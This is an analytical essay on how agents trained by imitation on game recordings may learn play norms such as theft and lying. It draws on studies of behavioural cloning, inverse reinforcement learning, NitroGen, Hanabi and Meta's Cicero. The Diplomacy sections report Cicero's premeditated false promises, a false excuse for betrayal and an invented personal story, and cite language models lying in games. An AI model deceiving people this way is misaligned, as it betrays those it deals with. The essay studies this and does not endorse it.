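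The lack of a predictive relationship is weaker evidence than the difference in rates. Only about 30 students in the laboratory did not press the button, which makes a modest relationship hard to detect. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that their data favoured no relationship over some relationship by 5.6 to 1, which is moderate evidence. The students also may not have believed in the shocks, since on average they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure none would come. Still, most had felt very uncomfortable, and excluding those who were certain no shock would come didn't change the results.

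In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they compared real and hypothetical versions of the dilemma before Bostyn and colleagues did. People may treat mice differently from how they treat humans, though Bostyn and colleagues argue that the moral conflict is the same.

None of the students was playing a game, so a difference between behaviour in a game and outside it doesn't by itself show that the game has its own norm. The player may just have found it hard to imagine what she would do if the situation were real. The students were also more willing to hurt an animal with their own hands when the situation was real, though many people would expect the opposite. A developer correcting an agent for the unreality of its training data therefore could not safely assume that people are always more ruthless when nothing is at stake.

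### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

In September 2005, millions of *World of Warcraft* players faced an unplanned epidemic. Hakkar, a winged serpent in a new dungeon, could infect players with a disease called Corrupted Blood, which drained their characters' health and spread to anyone nearby. The disease was supposed to stay in the dungeon, but players teleported out with it, and their infected pets carried it into crowded cities. Strong characters survived, while weak ones died almost at once. Blizzard, the game's maker, tried to impose a quarantine and, when that failed, reset the servers.

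Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, argued that epidemiologists could learn from in-game outbreaks. Real people made their own decisions in the game, whereas a computer model contains only the behaviour its makers thought to include, and researchers may not infect a real city to study how people respond. Players with healing powers rushed to help, and may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infectious characters alive and catching the disease themselves. Lofgren and Fefferman thought players would react much like people in real danger, because many had put months of work into their characters and had friends in the game.

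Some players did not behave as though they were in danger. Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014) quotes Nick Yee, a virtual-worlds researcher who was playing at the time, calling the mass dying "simply hilarious". Some strong players infected weaker ones on purpose. Others, including Lofgren and Fefferman, exposed their characters out of curiosity.

Nautilus also found experts who disagreed about the comparison. Jeremy Bailenson, who studies virtual reality at Stanford, thought that avoiding the disease was close to a reflex, like flinching from a virtual ball, and that people's reflexes carry over better than their considered decisions. Castronova replied that losing a character is more like losing a pet than like dying. Castronova's view seems more accurate for this outbreak, since some players walked into the plague out of curiosity, which people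 don't usually do in real life and which a survival reflex should have prevented. Bailenson may still be right about players who have no time to think.

Lofgren agreed that nobody should apply the results directly to the real world. He and Fefferman had already called for checks against historical epidemics in their paper. But the game reminded him that people don't always follow sensible advice, and his later models of hospital infections include doctors and nurses who forget to wash their hands.

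Using the game to identify behaviours that an epidemic model should include is easier to defend than using it to estimate how common they are. A single player who infects herself out of curiosity shows that a model should allow for curiosity, but estimating how common that is would require a count of all the players. Blizzard kept no record of where players went, so Lofgren and Fefferman had to rely on forum posts and videos. A developer who trains an agent on recordings has a harder problem, because behavioural cloning reproduces the rates in its data whether or not they are right.

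*Even Recovering your Corpse was Lethal* (Naweed, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first empirical account of what players went through during the outbreak. It analyses the written recollections of 59 people, who remembered fear, broken norms and powerlessness, but also keeping their distance and coming together. The study asked them about the outbreak in light of COVID-19, so the pandemic may have affected what they remembered.

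In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013) used a game built for research, in which players could pay to protect themselves during simulated epidemics. Players took more precautions when protection was cheaper or when the game reported more cases. People outside the game probably respond in the same direction, but the share who take precautions at a given price may differ.

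### When a match is likely

Players are more likely to act in a game as they would outside it when they believe that their actions affect a real person. That belief removes the excuse that nobody is there to be wronged. The belief matters more than its truth, since the cook who needed onions was a bot. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Most players of *Fallout 3* were kind to characters they knew were software, and the players who spread Corrupted Blood on purpose knew they were killing other people's characters.

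How much a player herself stands to lose should also affect her conduct. Sharing an onion for a few points is weak evidence that someone would share her wages. In Kill Screen's *So a Scientist Walks into a WoW Plague*, Fefferman said of long-running games that a player's "moral core is there" even in a role, especially after years of work on a character who has friends.

Larger costs don't always change behaviour, though. On the American television show *Friend or Foe*, two contestants shared their winnings if both chose "friend". If only one chose "foe", that contestant took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) found that almost half the contestants chose "friend", and that this did not change as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000. So a real cost may be enough, even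 if it isn't large. However, the contestants were on television, and some may have been protecting their reputations.

The game should not invite players to do wrong. A developer could check whether it rewards harm, requires players to cause harm in order to continue, or has a name that suggests ruthlessness. The developer should also check that the player could have acted differently. If a game offers no way to surrender or share, a recording of a player who does neither does not show whether she would have, given the choice.

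Even when all these conditions hold, researchers need to compare conduct in the game with conduct outside it to establish a match. Oliveira and colleagues could invite their participants back, give each ten dollars and let them pass some of it to a stranger. If those who had shared more onions also gave more money, the participants' ranking by generosity in the game would match their ranking outside it. A developer would still need to know how much money they gave to learn how generous an agent should be.

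Among ordinary recordings, a promising case might be a cooperative game in which a player turns back for a wounded teammate, even though she will probably lose equipment she spent a week collecting. The game gives no points for the rescue, and she knows her teammate is a person who will otherwise lose just as much. A robot that learned from her to stop for someone who had fallen would be following a norm that also applies outside the game.

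## What a learner infers when the recording does not say it was play

A developer could pick out recordings like that rescue by hand, but a dataset of many thousands of hours mixes rescues with robberies, and few recordings show whether the people in them thought they were playing. The frame is then a hidden variable that affected what people did but does not appear in the data. What an agent learns from such recordings depends on how many of them show play, and on whether the agent copies what people did or tries to infer what they valued.

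### The average of play and earnest

Let w be the share of the recordings of a situation o in which the person was playing. A perfect behavioural cloning agent that cannot observe the frame learns

p(a | o) = w · p(a | o, play) + (1 − w) · p(a | o, everyday).

When the recordings do not say whether people were playing, a learner infers an average of how people act in play and how they act in earnest, weighted by how common each is in the data for that situation.

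Suppose a shop has goods on the counter and nobody in sight. People take the goods 60% of the time in play and 2% of the time in earnest, and 95% of the recordings are play. The agent takes them 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 2% = 57.1% of the time. People took them at the same rate across the whole dataset, so a developer who compared the two overall rates would find nothing wrong. But the agent steals just as often in a real shop as in a game, and in a real shop that is almost 29 times as often as people do.

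If the agent always chooses the most likely action, it takes the goods every time. It would stop completely if play fell below about 83% of the recordings, because leaving the goods would then be more likely than taking them. If the agent instead chooses actions in proportion to their probabilities, play would have to fall to about 14% of the recordings to bring its rate of theft down to 10%.

The weight w is specific to each situation and can differ from the share of play in the whole dataset. Suppose half of all recordings show play and half show people operating robots for pay. An unattended shop appears in one game recording in a hundred but in only one work recording in ten thousand. Play then accounts for 99% of the recorded shops, and the agent takes the goods 59.4% of the time. Thousands of hours of recorded warehouse work would do little to correct this unless the network generalised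 from warehouses to shops.

An agent that can see the frame learns the two rates separately. Suppose it learns them perfectly, but in a real shop it mistakes earnest for play one time in ten. It then takes the goods 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.8% of the time. That is far below 57.1%, but still nearly four times the human rate of 2%, and about three-quarters of the thefts happen when the agent gets the frame wrong.

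The 7.8% figure also depends on every training recording being marked correctly. A developer with millions of clips would probably leave the marking to software. If that software mislabeled 10% of the play recordings and 10% of the earnest ones, then out of every 100 recordings it would mark 14 as earnest, and 9.5 of those would show play. The agent would learn to take the goods 41% of the time when it thought the situation was real. If it also mistook a real shop for play 10% of the time, it would take the goods there 43% of the time. So when earnest recordings are rare, a small error rate in marking can undo most of the benefit.

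If all the recordings are of play, an agent that cannot see the frame takes the goods 60% of the time. An agent with an input for the frame is harder to predict, because that input is set to "play" in every example. A network that would steal 2% of the time in a real shop therefore gets the same training score as one that would steal 60% of the time. How often the agent would steal there depends on the network's design, its starting weights and what it learned from other data.

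### Causes that the learner cannot see

Other kinds of imitation have the same problem. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine training a driving agent on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide how to act. In their simplified version, the driver has two possible actions and the light tells her which is right, so she always scores 1. For any given positions and speeds, the light is on half the time, so the recordings show each action half the time. A perfect clone matches these rates exactly, but it does so by choosing at random, so it scores only 0.5.

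Zhang and colleagues found that cloning is safe if the learner observes everything the demonstrator used. It can also be safe when the learner misses a factor, as long as that factor does not affect both the choice of action and, by a separate route, how well the action turns out. If the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to which action was better, the clone would do as well as she did. A play frame fails this test, because it affects both whether people take the goods and whether taking them is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also found that imitation is sometimes possible where their general test rules it out, because of the exact numbers in the data.

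A longer recording might reveal the play frame. Someone who jumped onto the counter and spun round three times before taking the goods was probably playing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates causes that the demonstrator sees and the imitator does not from noise that neither sees. A play frame is the first kind. The paper's method uses the earlier part of each recording to correct for hidden causes, and it outperformed previous methods on simulated control tasks.

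But extra information can make an agent worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an agent that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the agent learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well, but on the road the light never comes on, because the agent brakes only if the light is already on. An agent that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better.

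De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment with agents that drove in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Agents that could see the car's recent path better predicted the demonstrator's driving than agents that could not see it. But when the agents that saw the path drove, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

An agent could misjudge whether a situation is play in a similar way. If all the earnest recordings came from warehouses with yellow lines on the floor, the agent might learn to leave goods alone only where it saw yellow lines. It could distinguish play from earnest perfectly in every test on similar recordings, then treat a real shop with a wooden floor as a game. Its error rate there would be 100% rather than 10%, and it would take the goods 60% of the time.

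De Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can act on many guesses about which features matter, then testing the guesses. The developer can ask the demonstrator what she would do in situations where the guesses lead to different actions, or let the agent act and score the results. For the shop, the developer could ask people what they would do in a real shop with no yellow lines. This requires new information from people that old recordings of play cannot provide.

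Researchers disagree about what causes this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers argued that these agents do not confuse causes, and that the problem is instead feedback, in which an agent's own errors lead it into situations the demonstrations did not cover. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation. Its examples include robot models that tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore their instructions. Engineers have found fixes for particular cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

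### Why inferring values does not escape the problem

A player who steals in a game may still have values that would stop her in a real shop. Inverse reinforcement learning seems to help because it tries to infer those values from her actions, but her actions also depend on her beliefs, and a recording shows neither directly.

Suppose Maya and Tom are both in the shop, looking at goods worth 5 to each of them. Maya would count hurting the shopkeeper as a loss of 1,000, but she is almost certain that he is software and puts the chance of hurting anyone at one in a thousand. Her expected loss from taking the goods is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Tom is certain that the harm is real but counts it as a loss of only 1, so his expected loss is also 1. Both take the goods. They would also make the same choice about goods of any other value, so a learner that sees them only in this game could not tell them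 apart, however long it watches.

In a real shop, Maya and Tom both know that taking the goods would hurt the owner. Maya now expects a loss of 1,000 and leaves the goods, while Tom still expects a loss of 1 and takes them. If q is the probability that a player assigns to real harm and c is how much she cares about it, the recordings reveal only the product qc, but an agent acting in the real shop needs to know c.

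When a recording does not say it was play, algorithms usually assume something about the player's beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choices alone are not enough to identify both what people want and what they believe. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call "rational expectations". That assumption would be correct for Maya, who is right that the shopkeeper is software. But an algorithm that models him as a person will set q at 1 and conclude that c is 1, which gives the agent Tom's values. With q at 0, as in the red-light example, the algorithm can learn nothing about c from her choice.

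Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from known values instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves. They could do this because they could safely assume that a professional wants to win. To do the same for a player in a shop, they would already need to know how much she cares about harm, which is what the algorithm is supposed to find out. The game's score can't substitute for that knowledge, because a player can care about things that earn no points.

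Recordings of the same people in both frames would help more. In a common model of imperfectly consistent choice, the probability of taking goods worth b is

1 / (1 + e^−(b − qc)).

With b = 1, a rate of 60% in play implies that qc is about 0.59, and a rate of 2% in earnest implies that qc is about 4.89. If people in earnest are certain that harm is real, then q is 1 and c is about 4.89, so they play as though the chance of real harm in the game were about 12%. Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify what she values, up to a constant.

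This calculation assumes that people care equally about harm in both frames, but a licence may also change how much they care. A player who robs another player knows that the loss is real, but may think it matters less because the victim agreed to the risk. If c were half as large in play, the same 60% would imply a 24% belief in real harm. The algorithm would need a further reason to attribute the difference to belief, value or both.

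Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person's conduct as the product of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes her biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. For any conduct and any reward function, some planner would produce that conduct from that reward function. A player who robs a shop may want the goods and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate robbery and reliably do whatever she hates most. More observations in more environments do not necessarily remove this ambiguity, though they can remove some others in inverse reinforcement learning.

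Most people would reject the second explanation as perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to make an algorithm reject it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the conduct unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. An algorithm therefore needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, and it cannot get these from observation alone.

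Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it can work well on well-specified problems, and that people judge one another's wishes successfully, which they attribute to shared assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which both the travellers and the system's designers knew were real. The system improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24%.

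Maya's case is also easier than the general one because she acts rationally on a true belief. The algorithm goes wrong only because its model of the scene is false, and assuming that players know they are playing would be enough to stop it from mistaking her for Tom. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out exactly how far a person can depart from several standard models of behaviour before an algorithm draws faulty conclusions about her reward function.

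Another partial remedy is to infer beliefs and values together and keep every explanation that fits. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who takes an indirect route through a neighbourhood with a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. Their algorithm keeps both explanations, and so did people who judged similar cases.

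An agent could act more cautiously if it kept both explanations of the theft. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to Maya's values and 99% to Tom's. In a real shop, the expected loss from taking the goods is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11, so the agent doesn't take goods worth 5. But this caution depends on the probabilities the developer chose at the start, because watching the game never changes them. If the developer had ruled out Maya's values at the start, the agent would steal.

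*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and training a model on them to infer reward from behaviour. This could teach the model a lot about how people pursue a goal. The method would be harder to apply to moral concern, because researchers can decide how much to pay a player for each bowl of soup but not how much she cares about a shopkeeper.

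### What NitroGen keeps and discards

The examples so far assume that the dataset includes every choice people made, but real datasets leave some out. One example is the dataset for *NitroGen*, a model that a team from Nvidia and several universities trained by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. The team chose videos with an input overlay, a picture of a game controller in the corner of the screen that lights up as the player presses buttons. Software located the controller in each video and read the player's actions from it, with 96% accuracy for buttons.

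NitroGen's developers then hid the controller from the model, which could otherwise have copied the highlighted buttons without learning to play. The dashboard light posed the same problem, but here the developers knew which cue to cover. They left in other distractions, such as livestream chats and requests to subscribe. A person would recognise these as signs that somebody is playing a game for an audience. The model has little basis for linking them to players' conduct, because every recording in its training data is play and the data contains no earnest behaviour for comparison.

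The model takes a single 256×256-pixel image and produces the next 16 controller actions. The team found no benefit from giving it earlier images as well, probably because one image of an action game usually shows enough to choose a suitable response. Their tests covered combat, navigation and game-specific tasks, so they show that one image is enough for much of the skill involved. But it might not be enough to tell whether the opponent on the screen has just surrendered, or whether two players agreed to fight.

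The team also removed the language-processing part of the original design, which came from GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots. As a result, the version for games cannot follow instructions, and nobody can tell it that a shop is real rather than part of a game. The team presents the model as a foundation for later work, which could add language and reinforcement learning.

The collection was originally larger, at 71,000 hours. When the team trained on all of it, the model too often predicted that the player would do nothing, so they kept a stretch of video only if the player was pressing a button or moving a stick in at least half of its time steps. This left 55% of the data. The filter makes sense for training an agent to play, but it may also remove examples of restraint, because a player who decides not to do something often presses nothing.

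Suppose 100 players come to the unattended shop, and 60 take the goods. Of the 40 who leave them, 20 walk on and 20 stand still to think. The filter removes the recordings of players who stand still, so 60 of the remaining 80 show a theft, and the rate rises from 60% to 75%. If half of the honest people in the earnest recordings also stand still, the filter removes nearly half of those recordings but only a fifth of the play recordings. The agent that took the goods 57.1% of the time would then take them 72.7% of the time.

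These numbers depend on a guess about how many people stand still when they hold back. Much of what the filter removes is probably waiting, reading or watching a story scene. Much restraint would survive the filter, since players move a stick when they walk away from a victim or look around. The filter is most likely to remove choices that people make in menus, such as sparing a prisoner, because players spend most of that time reading. *NitroGen* does not break down the discarded video by what the players were doing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

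The source of the videos may matter too. Input overlays first became popular with speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. A speedrunner will rob a shop if that saves time, but will also run past enemies that other players would stop to kill. Neither choice is much evidence of what she thinks is acceptable. The team sought a variety of games and skill levels, and both casual and expert players now use overlays, but all the videos came from 818 people who chose to publish them.

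Other developers alter the balance of actions during training. In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) trained agents at Sony on 41 matches of *Doom II* among ten people. They cut out the time players spent waiting to return to the match. Because players pressed some keys much more often than others, they also arranged the training examples so that a chosen action, such as attacking, appeared in half of them.

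This kind of balancing can make an agent more aggressive than the people it copies. Suppose a player fires in 10% of all frames but in only 5% of frames where an opponent has turned away. If training uses equal numbers of frames with and without firing, the agent's probability of firing at such an opponent rises from 5% to about 32%. Spick and colleagues balanced several actions in turn, so the real effect was probably smaller. A developer who knows the original rates can correct for it afterwards.

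The results also show that it helps to know which player's behaviour is being recorded. The players had very different styles. Some stayed near the edge of the map, while others ran straight for the centre. Agents trained on one player's matches took on that player's aggressive or passive style.

### Clips that players choose to save

General Intuition's data come largely from Medal, where players decide which clips to keep. The company describes each clip as a "unique, action-packed highlight". GamesBeat's interviewer asked de Witte whether the data are skewed because players upload their victories and not their worst matches. De Witte called the criticism shallow. He said the company has access to many kinds of data, including action data from games, and that it is better to start with a very large dataset and improve it than to start with a small one.

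This is a reasonable answer if the worry is about skill, since an agent that learns mainly from successful moves may play better, and variety across thousands of games helps it learn to navigate. The answer is weaker if the worry is about norms. If players save robberies more often than purchases, as in the potion-shop example, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the same inflated rate of robbery. The company's other data could correct the bias, but only if they include the ordinary moments that players don't save.

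When players save their victories, the clips also leave out what happens when wrongdoing fails. A player who steals a horse and escapes may save the clip, while one whom the guards kill may not. An algorithm inferring values or risks from these clips would estimate that theft is nearly always safe. Medal's recorder adds to the omissions because it keeps the seconds before the player presses the button. If a player saves the theft at once, then feels bad and returns the horse, the clip doesn't show the return.

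### Clones of human card players

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) tested whether clones learn the circumstances in which people choose an act. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards but her own. Players give one another a limited number of hints about colour or number, and the team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit.

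Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal content. In a move called the finesse, a player uses a hint about one card to prompt a partner to play a different card, about which she has received no hint. The play looks reckless to anyone who does not know the convention. For 193 such plays after colour hints, the chance of failure calculated from the literal information was 69.6%, but people failed only 5.7% of the time.

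Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 games between people from a community that teaches such conventions. For comparison, they trained a second clone in the same way on games between AI agents. Two copies of the clone trained on human games scored zero in every game they played together, so the researchers paired each clone with one of the original AI agents for 500 games.

The human clone learned the most common convention well. When its partner gave a colour hint about its newest card, it played that card at once, and it failed about 60 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. But it also played newest cards it had received no hint about, and 95.5% of those plays failed. That failure rate was 32 points higher than the literal information predicted, whereas people's was 49 points lower. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the clone had copied the act of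 playing such a card but not the situations in which people do it.

The clone of AI play did not have this problem. With the same partner, its failure rate on such cards was close to the literal prediction. Fukushima and Puphal take this as evidence that the partner alone did not cause the human clone's failures. But the comparison was not quite equal, because the partner shared the conventions that the AI clone had learned and seldom used the finesse. A person from the same community might also have misread some of its hints. The human clone's result also rests on few plays.

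This second explanation would be just as relevant to play norms. In it, the agent learned from people who shared an understanding and then acted on that understanding with a partner who did not share it, as the delivery robot does when it shoves pedestrians.

Fukushima and Puphal found that the human clone's losses depended on how rare a situation was in the training data, not on how much the convention mattered there. Plays of cards without hints made up about 1 or 2% of the total. More data may therefore help. When they increased the AI clone's training set from 1,858 to 20,000 games, the correlation between its conventions and those of the original agents rose from 0.84 to 0.97. They did not test the clones that other researchers have trained on almost 150,000 human games and then improved with reinforcement learning.

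In Hanabi, the clone's input included the hints, so it had the information it needed to learn. A larger dataset of video games can also supply more examples of a rare situation, but if no recording shows whether the players were playing or in earnest, more data will only bring the agent closer to the average of playful and earnest behavior.

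## What language agents learned from Diplomacy and role-play

Lying is an accepted part of the board game Diplomacy, unlike Hanabi, where players share one aim and have no reason to mislead each other. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an agent that had learned from millions of messages between Diplomacy players. Cicero is the best-documented case of an agent trained on human play in which people may lie. Its makers described how they dealt with the lies, and other researchers later checked how honest Cicero was.

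In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs. Then everyone submits orders at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Forces of equal strength block each other, so a player needs allies to make progress, but every ally is also a rival. A player who breaks a promise may lose allies, but her opponents accepted that risk when they agreed to play, just as poker players accept bluffing.

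### How Cicero's makers dealt with the lies

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Players exchanged about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of these games. The team applied behavioural cloning to conversation by training a language model, already trained on internet text, to predict each message a player sent, given the board, the recent moves and all of that player's conversations.

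A plain clone would have made promises that had nothing to do with its moves. The team therefore attached an "intent" to each message, meaning a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. The model learned

p(message | situation, intent),

and during a game a separate planning program supplied the intent.

The recordings contained players' moves but not their intents, so the team had to infer the intents. The obvious choice, using the moves that players went on to make, would have taught the model to lie. Suppose 100 players attack Belgium, and 80 of them had promised to support it. A model trained on those labels would promise support 80% of the time when it intended to attack. Instead, the team used a second model to predict the moves that the conversation implied. The 80 false promises stayed in the data as examples of what to write when planning to support Belgium, which taught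 the model to match its words to its plan.

The second model needed honest examples to learn from. The team estimated how likely someone was to write a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5% of turns where this was most likely. With this and other adjustments, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time on a small test set, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The team describes this filter only for the second model. The model that wrote Cicero's messages apparently learned from nearly all the conversations, although later accounts sometimes describe Cicero as trained only on truthful dialogue.

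During games, Cicero based each message on the move it planned at that moment, which Bakhtin and colleagues say maximised its honesty. But it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest one. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year did not depend on anything Cicero had decided to do.

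The planner chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a).

Here u(a) is the expected score, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would play a after the same conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to hold its position, and people in that situation hold 50% of the time and launch a particular surprise attack 1% of the time. The attack carries an extra penalty of 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012, so Cicero attacks if that raises its expected score by more than 0.012. An average player's score is 0.143, so human habits of keeping promises restrained the planner only slightly.

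Filters then removed unsuitable messages. One rejected messages that made Cicero's planned moves seem less likely. Another estimated how eight possible messages would affect Cicero's score and discarded the worst three when the estimates differed enough. This second filter, which the team set to act about 15% of the time, was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the victim. The team thus tried to prevent false statements but deliberately allowed concealment.

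Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were facing an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues claimed they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Members of the team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, added that Cicero might change its mind about a move but "does not intentionally lie".

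### How often people lie in Diplomacy

Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, asked Diplomacy players to mark whether each message they sent was truthful and whether they believed each message they received. Over twelve games and about 17,000 messages, senders marked roughly 5% as lies. Recipients were poor at spotting lies, and a trained model that took the balance of power into account did nearly as well. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the same lies into categories and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages.

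An agent that copied these players perfectly would therefore lie in about one message in twenty. Cicero sent 128 messages in an average game, which would include about six lies at that rate. Even one lie may decide the game if it comes just before an attack.

### The deceptive exchanges and the later count

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 preprint, published 2024) disputes the claim that Cicero was honest. Park and colleagues read transcripts of its games and found exchanges that Bakhtin and colleagues had not reported. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

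In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. On a third occasion, Cicero stopped working for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These exchanges are strong evidence against the claim that Cicero never set out to mislead anyone, but weaker evidence against the claim that it was "largely honest", because Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not estimate how common such exchanges were.

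In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and told the players beforehand that they would face a computer. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used software to identify the moves each message committed its sender to, then compared them with the orders the sender submitted.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected |
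|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

By these figures, Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did. But only 51% of the software's detections were correct, and it missed 29% of the broken commitments. If its false alarms were spread evenly over all messages, the real difference would be larger than the table shows. But if it made more mistakes with people's English than with Cicero's, there might be no difference.

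The software also checked only specific moves. It could not have detected the story about the girlfriend, and it missed a human player's false agreement to an alliance. Cicero could therefore keep most of its commitments about moves and still produce the deceptions that Park and colleagues found.

Players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But their suspicions are poor evidence of lying. People reported telling one another 45 lies, and recipients suspected 162 messages in all but correctly identified only five of the lies.

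People also admitted to 273 lies to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers of lies by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, a sixfold difference. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent one another. About 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to people, so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, recordings of people playing against software may contain more deceit than recordings of the same people playing together, and an agent that copied them would lie to people too often.

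### Copied deception and planned deception

The story about the girlfriend probably came from the human data. The planner dealt only with moves, so it could not have chosen the story for its usefulness. Bakhtin and colleagues report that their model tended to invent details about its personal life and earlier games because players often discussed such things. To reduce this, they blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet".

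A person who wrote that he had been on the phone was probably telling the truth. The remark became false when Cicero repeated it, so Cicero was not showing that it had learned lying is acceptable. The game's rules allow lying, but that is also a poor excuse, because Cicero's opponents had agreed to risk lies about armies and probably had not agreed to let a machine pretend to be a person.

The attack on Russia seems more likely to have come from the planner, which would break an agreement whenever the expected gain exceeded a small penalty. The promise to England is harder to explain, and could have come from planning, imitation or both. The filter for valuable messages may have favoured words that kept England off its guard. But the dialogue model also received Cicero's conversation with Germany as input, and its training data included messages that people had written to neighbours they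 were about to attack. Cicero's intents gave its makers little control over the promise, because it concerned what France would do if somebody invaded, not an order for the current turn.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) attributes Cicero's deception to the pursuit of goals in a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans. This explains Cicero's attack on Russia well, but not its claim to have a girlfriend.

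Planning can produce deception without human examples. The poker program Pluribus learned by playing against itself and, as Park and colleagues note, bluffed people into folding. The evidence from language models is less clear, because they have all learned from human text. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) placed 38 models in a game with hidden roles and an invented history of play, and every model lied at least once when it had a reason to. Park and colleagues mention that GPT-4 tended to lie in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures. Nobody had trained these models for the particular game, but they could have learned to lie from stories, forum posts or transcripts of similar games.

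Researchers could separate the two causes by building four versions of Cicero. They would train one dialogue model on all the conversations and another on only those without suspected lies, then pair each model with two planners, one that maximises the score and one that predicts what people would do. They would compare every message with the agent's plan when it sent the message, because comparing messages with the final orders would count changes of plan as lies.

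Suppose 4% of the full version's messages are false. If removing the lies from the data reduces this to 1% whichever planner is used, the data were the main cause. If the rate falls only when the planner stops maximising the score, the planning was the main cause. If either change alone lowers the rate, the false messages depended on both the human examples and a planner that maximised the score. No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a later agent, Richelieu, that improved through self-play. Comparing it with Cicero would be hard to interpret because the two agents differ in much more than their use of human data.

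### What else the players' writing contained

Human data can also pass on habits unrelated to what a game permits. Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that Cicero overused "he", "him" and "his" when it discussed other players. In the webDiplomacy messages, 75% of the pronouns they counted were masculine and 1% were feminine.

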